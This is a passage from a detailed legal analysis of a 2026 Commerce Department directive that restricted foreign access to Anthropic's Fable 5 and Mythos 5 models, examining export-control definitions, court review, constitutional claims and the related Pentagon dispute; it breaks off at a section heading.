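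The directive's weakness is its scope. The rule defines a military-intelligence service as an intelligence or reconnaissance body of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Lutnick restricted every foreign person in the world, including a hospital in Lyon and any Canadian on Anthropic's payroll, on the grounds that such bodies might obtain the models. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. The bureau's earlier letters about chips concerned specific buyers in China and often preceded public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

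The government can reply that a GRU officer could open an account in Germany under a false name. The rule covers the listed intelligence services wherever they are, and Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably check its users' nationality. BIS also restricts sales to third countries because goods can be diverted through them. In November 2026 it added licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand for this reason, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

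If an officer from a listed country can pose as a German online, that could justify restrictions beyond the listed countries, but probably not on all foreigners. In November BIS chose five countries and exempted qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The June directive made no distinctions among foreign users and did not restrict Americans, although the same officer could presumably pose as an American.

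The rest of section 744.22 also reads like a rule for suspicious individual sales. A licence applicant must disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence user or use, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for the hospital in Lyon, it would have had nothing to disclose, and BIS would probably still have refused.

### What happens when a foreign engineer sends a prompt

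Suppose a French engineer works in California on a temporary visa and asks Fable 5 to check some code. Her prompt goes to a server in the United States, the model runs there, and an answer appears on her screen. The regulations lead to a result in five steps:

1. On a temporary visa, she counts as a foreign person. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the rule on deemed exports also spares people with certain protected immigration status.
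2. Nothing has left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an ordinary export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and both the prompt and the answer stayed inside it.
3. Anthropic could still have made a deemed export to France, assuming that is her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, but only if it released technology or source code to her.
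4. "Release" has its own definition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, she must inspect something in a way that reveals technology or source code to her, or receive them in a spoken or written exchange.
5. She has received an answer and has not seen the weights, the source code or the design. Anthropic has therefore not released the model to her, though it may have released controlled technology if the answer contains any.

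The definition of "release" comes from a 2016 BIS rule. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained at the time that a brief glimpse of an item may not count as a release. BIS said the same of potential access, which reveals nothing by itself.

If a colleague in her employer's Paris office sends the same prompt, Anthropic does transmit the answer out of the United States, but the model itself stays on the server.

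The EAR's definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code". Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version, object code, that people mostly cannot read. A company may therefore give a foreign employee in California a finished program without making a deemed export, while sending the same program to Paris would be an ordinary export.

Weights don't fit neatly into either category. They are numbers that people cannot read, so if they count as software, they look more like object code than source code, and Anthropic could argue that even giving them to the engineer in California was not a deemed export. The government has the stronger argument because it can call weights "technology" instead. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both treat them as technology, and so did BIS in 2025.

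The government might also rely on the EAR's rule about "access information", such as passwords. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) clarified that, under this rule, a release of software includes a release of object code. A government lawyer could argue that giving a foreign customer a login therefore amounts to giving them the program. But the Bureau's published text applies only when a company knows that the password will lead to a release. A Fable 5 login lets a customer send prompts but does not open the model's files, so the lawyer would have to assume that using the model counts as a release, which is the point in dispute. Even for encryption software, which has a special definition of export, the Bureau's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* refers to downloading.

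Lutnick used these ordinary definitions. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, his letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person. Answering a prompt does not obviously fit any of these categories. Anthropic could have kept its service running and argued the point later, but only under threat of criminal penalties.

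### What BIS had told cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already considered remote use in advisory opinions for companies that asked how the rules applied to them. BIS (2009) told one company that renting out computing power was outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. It added that a provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. To keep Fable 5 available to Americans in June 2026, Anthropic would have had to ask customers about their nationality.

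In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). That conclusion is of limited help to Anthropic's foreign researchers, because they may work directly with the company's own model weights.

The closest match to the Fable 5 case is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned online stores whose customers use an application on the provider's server instead of downloading it. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software", even when foreign government users ran certain encryption programs this way.

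Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected to this because a foreign customer uses an online photo editor exactly as if it were on their own computer. The same is true of a model. If export controls are meant to deny an adversary an ability, it shouldn't matter where the file is stored. But BIS had considered that situation and decided that it did matter. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

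The opinions do not bind BIS in every case. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) warned early on that they covered a limited range of situations, and BIS stated in the 2009 opinion that different facts may lead to different obligations. The facts here differ because Anthropic supplies the program as well as the computing power, whereas the customer in 2009 brought their own program and rented only the computing power. The 2014 opinion covers programs that belong to the provider, but an ordinary application mostly processes what the customer puts in, while a model can give customers knowledge they never had. BIS also left itself room in 2014 when it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". That remark is probably the government's best support in the three opinions, and it supports control of the information a model provides more than control of every use.

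### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control, and the law is different for each.

The weights are the easiest case. A licence requirement would apply when Anthropic sent the files abroad or gave a foreign employee in the United States access to them. It would not affect ordinary customers, because the weights stay in the United States and only access crosses the border, as Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 could therefore have stayed on sale. The requirement would be hard on foreign researchers at Anthropic, however, and Rozenshtein warns that over time it would make foreign talent difficult to recruit.

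Whether the EAR covers particular outputs is a harder question. The EAR covers information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 explained to someone in Paris how to build such software, the answer could itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it abroad. This theory doesn't depend on whether the user ever receives the model. It would affect only people who ask for and get dangerous help, not an engineer checking an ordinary program or someone asking for a recipe.

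Mayer Brown identifies two gaps in the order's legal basis. The statute refers to information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, while BIS's own regulations use the word "required". Lutnick also did not name any item for which the models were necessary or required. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter restricted two models by name and did not mention outputs. It also argues that BIS's view of potential access makes it hard for the agency to control answers that do not exist yet.

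The government would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, arguing that if the filters do not work, any foreign user might obtain a controlled answer, so all foreign users must be barred. Rozenshtein accepts that this argument is possible but notes that it depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides dispute. The argument is more persuasive for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than for Fable 5. On the public evidence so far, one narrow jailbreak seems a weak reason to treat every conversation with Fable 5 as a likely export of attack technology.

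To produce the shutdown, the directive had to cover access to the running model. Covering access affects the most people by far. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that send requests to a model in the background, because a foreign employee or contractor might be using the model without knowing it.

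The strongest argument for controlling access rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can reproduce the model's abilities this way, the government can argue that access gradually releases the technology. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, because it has complained of distillation by foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek.

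Harvard Law Review replies with the example of object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR excludes object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of laborious extraction does not amount to a release. This argument works well for foreign users inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export.

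A better reply for those users is that distillation takes many questions and produces a new model with its own weights. The engineer in Paris who has one piece of code to check is not distilling anything. A limit on automated bulk use would address the danger far more precisely. It is also unclear whether the government had distillation in mind. According to Hoefer, that explanation came from a single-sourced report, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

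### Had Anthropic already published the model?

The EAR does not apply to software that its owner has distributed widely to the public, and Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion. Mythos 5 could not qualify, because only selected organisations ever had access to it. The public could use Fable 5 for three days but could not obtain a copy. If using a model is different from receiving it, Anthropic has not distributed Fable 5 to the public, and the exclusion does not cover it.

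The exception is therefore most useful as a fallback, because Anthropic would need it only if a court decided that each answer Fable 5 gives counts as a release of the model. By that reasoning, Anthropic had already released the model to anyone who wanted it. The government would have trouble explaining why that was not publication, though it could point out that users had no right or ability to pass the model on.

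### What the chip rule and the pending bill suggest

Five months after the recall, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with remote access again, this time to computer chips. Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, since 19 November a licence has been required for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

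The rule tries to limit remote use by controlling chips. BIS had taken a similar approach in January, when it agreed to consider some chip sales to China case by case if buyers met conditions that included safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. If BIS thought that remote use was itself an export, it could have required a licence from anyone in the United States who sold computing time to a Chinese company. Its choice to regulate the hardware instead is consistent with its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export.

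This is evidence against the June theory, but not an admission. An agency may choose the safer of two legal routes without giving up the other, and renting out a chip is different from supplying a model. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so the rule may not reveal much about what BIS's own lawyers think.

BIS cannot easily apply this method to Fable 5. It can attach conditions to the export of a chip to Malaysia, but nothing comparable goes abroad when a model runs on an American server. If a developer put a model's weights in a foreign data centre, though, that would be an ordinary export, and BIS could make the licence depend on who was allowed to use the model there.

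Like the chip rule, the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, suggests that BIS lacked this power. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer from the bill that legislators believed so. On its own, this inference is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. It deserves more weight here because BIS itself had told companies much the same thing.

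The government can answer with ECRA's statement of policy, in which Congress called for the government to regulate the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". On this view, it should not matter whether a foreigner buys a copy of a program or a subscription to it. But the passage concerns a "release", and Congress wanted the government to identify the technologies first.

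### Other powers the government could have used

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have put the models on its control list, which assigns a number to each type of controlled product. The Biden-era rule created an entry for closed model weights, 4E091. Reddie describes the entry as existing but unenforced. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, but in guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" for the rule. Officials could have revived the entry or written a new one with technical thresholds. Every developer would then have known whether its models were covered, but BIS would have needed time to draft the entry.

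Mayer Brown suggests a faster form of listing, the temporary 0Y521 category, which BIS can use for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. This would fix the directive's problem of singling out one company, but not the problem of remote access, because a list entry determines which products need a licence without changing the definition of "export".

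The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with services more directly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia under the Act already cover certain "cloud-based services", according to Harvard Law Review. A president needs a declared emergency to use the Act, and the existing one on information technology fits poorly because it was designed for imports and named foreign adversaries. A new declaration could solve that problem, but it would not remove the Act's exemption for "informational materials", which protects the exchange of information with foreigners. Fable 5's answers may fall under this exemption, as the customer that sued over the directive has argued. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

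Section 4817, one of the provisions Lutnick cited, bars the Secretary from using it to control technology covered by the emergency statute's exemptions. Harvard Law Review's statement that the EAR has no exemption for informational materials is therefore not quite true of this section. If a model's answers are informational materials, the argument also weakens the emerging-technology ground for the order, but it does not affect the military-intelligence rule.

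The closest existing authority for the order was section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what American persons may do for certain foreign users, even when they export nothing. BIS mentioned it in the 2009 opinion, warning cloud providers that they could need a licence if they knew their service would directly assist certain foreign weapons programmes. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) extended such limits to support for military intelligence in particular countries. Lutnick could have used this section to forbid Anthropic from knowingly serving the GRU, and a separate licence requirement to keep the weights in the country. Either order would have been much easier to defend than the one he sent, but neither would have required Anthropic to cut off the hospital in Lyon, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed on the market.

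## Can courts review or stop such an order?

A federal judge can suspend an order like the June directive within days if someone with a right to sue asks and shows a good chance of winning. Anthropic never asked for a suspension. One of its customers did, but dropped the case after Fable 5 returned. Congress has barred the usual kind of legal challenge to export-control decisions. The kind that remains is so limited that a judge could think the government had misread the law and still let the order stand.

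### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that runs on Anthropic's models. On 23 June it sued the United States in the federal trial court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the directive applied to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

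The company asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, which suspends an order while a case continues. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded three statutes: ECRA, the emergency-powers act IEEPA, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies act and how courts review them.

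Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That wording follows the test for a preliminary injunction, which requires a plaintiff to show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm. Courts in Washington generally accept lost business as irreparable only if it threatens the company's survival. Legion argued that AI moves so fast that it could never catch up after falling behind while Fable 5 was offline. It would also have had to show that it would probably win, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an injunction. The government would have cited national security on the public interest.

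No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms the dismissal. The firm quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". The firm's published criticism of the directive therefore comes from lawyers for one side of the case.

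Spencer Fane did not give the terms of the dismissal. The federal government normally has 60 days to answer a lawsuit, and a plaintiff who withdraws before then can usually file again, so Legion could probably sue again if Lutnick reimposed the controls.

### Whether a customer can sue

To have standing to sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. Legion had clearly lost something, but the government could have disputed the cause, because Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, and Anthropic switched off the model. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* called the shutdown voluntary "in a manner of speaking". Legion anticipated this objection and wrote that "Anthropic took no independent action" but had obeyed under threat of enforcement, according to TechRadar's *'Way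 out of line'*.

The law favours Legion here. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court accepted that the government can cause an injury through someone else if its action has a "determinative or coercive effect" on that person. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) it let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because the rules were likely to reduce fuel sales. A letter that threatens a supplier with criminal penalties is at least as coercive as the government's action in either case.

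Legion's case was stronger because its Canadian developers lost access under the directive's own terms. The directive allowed Americans in the United States to keep using Fable 5, so a company with only American staff would have had to explain why it was not suing Anthropic for lacking a nationality check.

A ruling against the directive would probably have helped too, since Fable 5 returned the day after the directive was withdrawn. But by then Anthropic had also agreed terms with the government. If a judge had struck down the directive during those talks, the company might have left Fable 5 offline until they ended.

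### Would the withdrawal have ended the case?

After Lutnick withdrew the controls, the government could have asked the judge to dismiss Legion's case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Legion would then have needed an exception to the mootness rule to continue the case.

The more promising exception to mootness stops defendants from avoiding judgment by suspending the disputed conduct and resuming it later. The Supreme Court applied it to a national-security case in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued because the government had put him on the No Fly List. The government took him off and declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The justices held unanimously that the case could continue. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat its conduct, and the declaration did not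 rule out relisting Fikre if he did the same things again.

Lutnick promised less than the government did in *Fikre*, because he expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls. The government could argue that a second order would respond to new facts, such as a worse jailbreak, and so raise a new dispute. But the main legal issue, whether ECRA covers remote use of a model, would be the same, which gave Legion a good argument that its case was not moot.

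Courts also make an exception for government acts that end too soon for a full review and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. The directive's 18 days were certainly too short, since the Supreme Court found in a 2016 case about government contracts that even two years was not enough. But an is-informed letter has no fixed term, and courts would have time to review one that stayed in force for years. Legion would also have had to show that it was itself likely to lose access again, which is harder than showing that some developer will receive another letter.

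### The narrow review that Congress left

Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the APA, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary, poorly explained or contrary to law. But Congress excluded "functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's judicial review provisions. Legion invoked the APA anyway, and might have argued that an order outside ECRA's limits is not a function exercised under ECRA. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, has applied the exclusion even when companies accused the Commerce Department of exceeding the statute.

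Those companies had to bring an older kind of claim, that the agency had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Judge Katsas set out the requirements in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022):

1. Congress has not expressly ruled out every form of judicial review.
2. The plaintiff has no other procedure for raising the claim.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

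A challenger to the June directive could probably meet the first two requirements, because the government stopped contesting them in a case FedEx brought under the same statute. The third is very hard to meet. Judge Millett wrote in that case, *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), that "garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough", and compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw late in an American football game. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a case about a licence to store nuclear waste, and warned that an easier test would let plaintiffs evade the limits Congress had placed on lawsuits.

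This standard weakens much of the case against the order. Critics say that the government misread "export", disregarded its own advisory opinions and claimed a power that Congress was still debating. *Changji* contains an answer to each kind of argument. The plaintiff was a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, which the department had barred from receiving American exports because it found that the mill used forced labour. The mill argued that ECRA's provision on such listings mentioned weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not human rights. The court ruled for the government:

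- **Catch-all power.** ECRA lets the Secretary take "any other action" needed to carry out the Act unless the law prohibits it, and the court held that this covered the listing. Government lawyers could say the same of a letter about AI models.
- **Pending bills.** Both chambers of Congress had passed versions of a bill to add human-rights abuses to the provision. The court refused to infer that the power was missing, because Congress might only have wanted to end the argument. The Remote Access Security Act would probably fare no better as evidence.
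- **Broken regulations.** The judges doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it merely violates its own rules. That would make it difficult to argue that Lutnick stretched BIS's regulation on military intelligence.

Katsas added that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

The challengers would be left with ECRA's own text. They could argue that Lutnick apparently skipped the public process that section 4817 requires before interim controls. That requirement looks like the kind of "specific and unambiguous statutory directive" that an agency may not disregard. But winning on this point would not defeat the military-intelligence ground. To defeat both grounds, the challengers would have to show that using a model remotely is plainly not an export under the statute's definition, which is close to the one in the regulations. They may well have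 the better reading, but it is less clear that a judge would find the government's reading plainly unlawful.

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that required judges to interpret statutes for themselves, may not help challengers because it was based on the APA, which does not apply here. A challenger could argue that the D.C. Circuit designed its test to be stricter than *Chevron* deference, which no longer exists. But the Supreme Court kept the strict standard in *NRC v. Texas*, a year after *Loper Bright*.

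### Clear authority for major powers

Under the major-questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2022 to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, and in 2023 to stop the cancellation of student debt.

If remote use counts as an export, BIS could decide which foreigners may use almost any online service that runs on American software. That power is much broader than the directive itself, which the government would call small and targeted because it covered only two models for less than three weeks. In the 2022 case, the Court looked at how far the agency's theory could reach, and a judge who did the same here could easily find this a major question.

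The tariff ruling of February 2026, *Learning Resources*, offers challengers only limited help. Only three of the six justices in the majority, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major-questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress has long given presidents wide discretion. Export controls are closer to foreign affairs than tariffs are, so fewer justices might apply the doctrine to them.

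The major-questions doctrine also conflicts with the ultra vires test. If ECRA is unclear about remote access, the doctrine favours the challenger because Congress has not clearly granted the power, but the government wins under the ultra vires test because Congress has not clearly prohibited it. The importers did not face this problem, since ECRA's limit on review did not apply to them. The Supreme Court has not said which rule should prevail, and the answer could decide a challenge to another order like the June directive.

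### Free speech

ECRA's exclusion refers to the APA but not the Constitution, and the Supreme Court requires Congress to be explicit if it wants to bar constitutional claims. A developer could therefore bring a First Amendment claim without having to meet the ultra vires test.

It would call the directive a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts are especially suspicious of such orders. Officials who require a licence to speak must normally decide quickly, follow definite standards and allow prompt review by a judge. Lutnick's letter included none of these protections. But the argument works only if providing an AI model counts as speech.

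The closest cases are two about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that his code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, but said that national-security interests could outweigh that protection.

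Model weights have a weaker claim to being speech than Bernstein's code, because nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. The panel in his case stressed that it was not treating all software as expression. A model's answers look much more like speech, since they consist of sentences and working code, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Anthropic could argue that it shapes them through training, as an editor shapes a magazine. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

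Users have their own First Amendment claim, because the amendment also protects the right to receive information. Legion could have asserted this right as an American company, but its Canadian staff probably could not, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. Legion's argument about IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" is related because, according to Harvard Law Review, the exemption reflects First Amendment values.

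If a court accepted that the directive restricted speech, the government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It held that keeping Americans' data from China justified the law, and it gave weight to the government's predictions about security.

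The directive would be less likely than the TikTok law to pass this test. Congress wrote that law after years of investigation and failed negotiations, and gave the owner at least 270 days. Lutnick acted a day after a phone call, and he restricted access for all foreigners to keep the models from a few countries' military-intelligence services. A court might also apply a stricter standard if it decided that he had restricted Fable 5 because of the information in its answers. The government would reply that it was concerned about working attack code, which does damage regardless of the ideas it expresses. A First Amendment challenge to an order this broad would have a reasonable chance of success if judges treated the answers as speech, but no appeals court has settled whether they are.

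Anthropic could also have argued that the order was punishment for criticising the administration. That claim depends on the government's motive, so a court would not have to decide whether a model's output counts as speech. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin accepted a retaliation argument in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In June the government could cite the jailbreak as its reason, though Hegseth's public celebration would have been useful evidence for Anthropic.

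### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means a warning and a hearing. The most useful precedent for Anthropic is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by the federal committee that screens foreign investment. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. They ruled that the government had to tell Ralls about the proposed action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before depriving it of its property.

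Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no facts, and Anthropic says it received only a verbal description of the jailbreak, so *Ralls* looks like a strong precedent. Other developers could not see what evidence BIS considered sufficient either, because is-informed letters are private.

The government has three possible answers. First, it could say that Anthropic had no protected interest to lose, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. It made a similar argument in the Pentagon dispute, denying that it had taken away any "vested liberty or property interest", according to MLex's *US government pushes for judgment against Anthropic case over risk designation* (2026). Second, it could argue that the matter was urgent, since officials may act first in an emergency if they offer a prompt hearing afterwards. Third, it could say that Anthropic got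 a hearing of sorts in the phone calls before the order and the talks that led to the order's withdrawal.

The directive also stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners inside the United States and from letting its own foreign employees work on the models, which weakens the argument about foreign trade. Urgency might excuse withholding unclassified evidence on the first evening, but it is a poor excuse for withholding it for another two weeks, if that is what happened.

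Legion would have found a due-process claim much harder. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's right to receive public payments, so many residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Anthropic's customers were in much the same position.

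Even a successful claim might not have brought Fable 5 back. In *Ralls*, the court gave the company the right to see the evidence and reply, but did not stop the president from reaching the same decision again. A judge could have ordered Lutnick to disclose his unclassified reasons and left the controls in place while Anthropic responded.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A company with a large claim would have six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. That court could not have restored access to Fable 5. But a claim for past losses does not become moot when an order ends, so this is the only one of these claims that was largely unaffected by the withdrawal.

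A takings claim would still probably fail. When a regulation restricts property without seizing it, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Anthropic kept the weights, sold its other models throughout and had Fable 5 back within three weeks. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Export controls are also a familiar risk for technology companies, though a developer could fairly say it did not expect them to apply to a chatbot.

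Customers have an even weaker claim. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, so a buyer named Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had only frustrated the contract, not taken it.

A compensation case might not settle whether the order was legal either. In 2024 the appeals court that hears these cases let landlords seek payment for the federal ban on evictions during the pandemic, even though the Supreme Court had concluded that the agency probably lacked the power to impose the ban. The landlords could claim a taking because officials had acted within their normal duties. A judge could therefore decide whether the government owed Anthropic money without deciding whether ECRA covers remote access.

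### Why a developer may prefer to negotiate

Anthropic had the strongest claims, and it had already sued this administration in March over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic PBC v U.S. Department of War*, which showed that a court could act quickly. But Anthropic stayed out of Legion's case in June. When asked about the lawsuit, it said it was "grateful to the administration", Bloomberg reported.

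The Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to drop limits on military use, which Amodei refused to do. In the June dispute, the government wanted better protection against a jailbreak, which Anthropic could provide without abandoning a principle. Lawyers at Mayer Brown describe "directives and negotiations" as the tools available to the Commerce Department, and the directive gave Anthropic a reason to negotiate. Officials could lift it at any time, while a lawsuit would probably have led to months of appeals under a test that plaintiffs rarely meet. Investors in Anthropic's planned share sale would not have welcomed a second court battle with the government while the company's newest product was offline.

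In theory, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running and defended itself if the government prosecuted. A criminal court would have had to decide what "export" means without applying the ultra vires test, and any serious doubt should have favoured the defendant. But few executives would risk the penalties to test that definition. A wilful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties are possible even without proof that a company knew it was breaking the rules, as FedEx's case showed.

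A settlement can also weaken a company's later court challenge, as FedEx found. BIS accused it of helping customers to export goods without licences, and the company settled for $370,000 in 2011 and for $500,000 after a second accusation in 2017. Both times it gave up its right to seek judicial review of the settlement. When it later sued over BIS's interpretation, the D.C. Circuit rejected its complaint that the rules were unclear, partly because the two settlements showed that it had known of the interpretation for years, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). Government lawyers could similarly cite Anthropic's commitments of 30 June as evidence that the company knows how BIS reads the law and has adapted to it.

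If developers keep settling, the lawsuits will come mostly from customers, who have weaker claims and little reason to continue once the product returns. Legion's case outlasted the outage by a few weeks at most. A ruling is more likely if an order stays in force for months, or if the government demands something that a developer will not give up. Officials can influence both how long an order lasts and what it demands, and withdrawing it early usually removes the plaintiff's reason to continue.

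## What do the rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show?

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused what the government asked for and pursued its case to judgment in two courts. In August 2026 a federal trial judge in San Francisco ruled that officials had punished the company for its public statements. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel measure. The two rulings are the best evidence so far of how judges respond when the government calls a commercial AI model a security risk, though neither court considered export controls.

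### The dispute and the two designations

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Hegseth answered that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon.

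On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

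In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice. Such designations exclude a company's products from government procurement on security grounds. The two rest on different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress requires challenges under one statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
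|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Pentagon's national-security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
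| Standard of review | Ordinary review under the APA, plus constitutional claims | A similar test written into the Act |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

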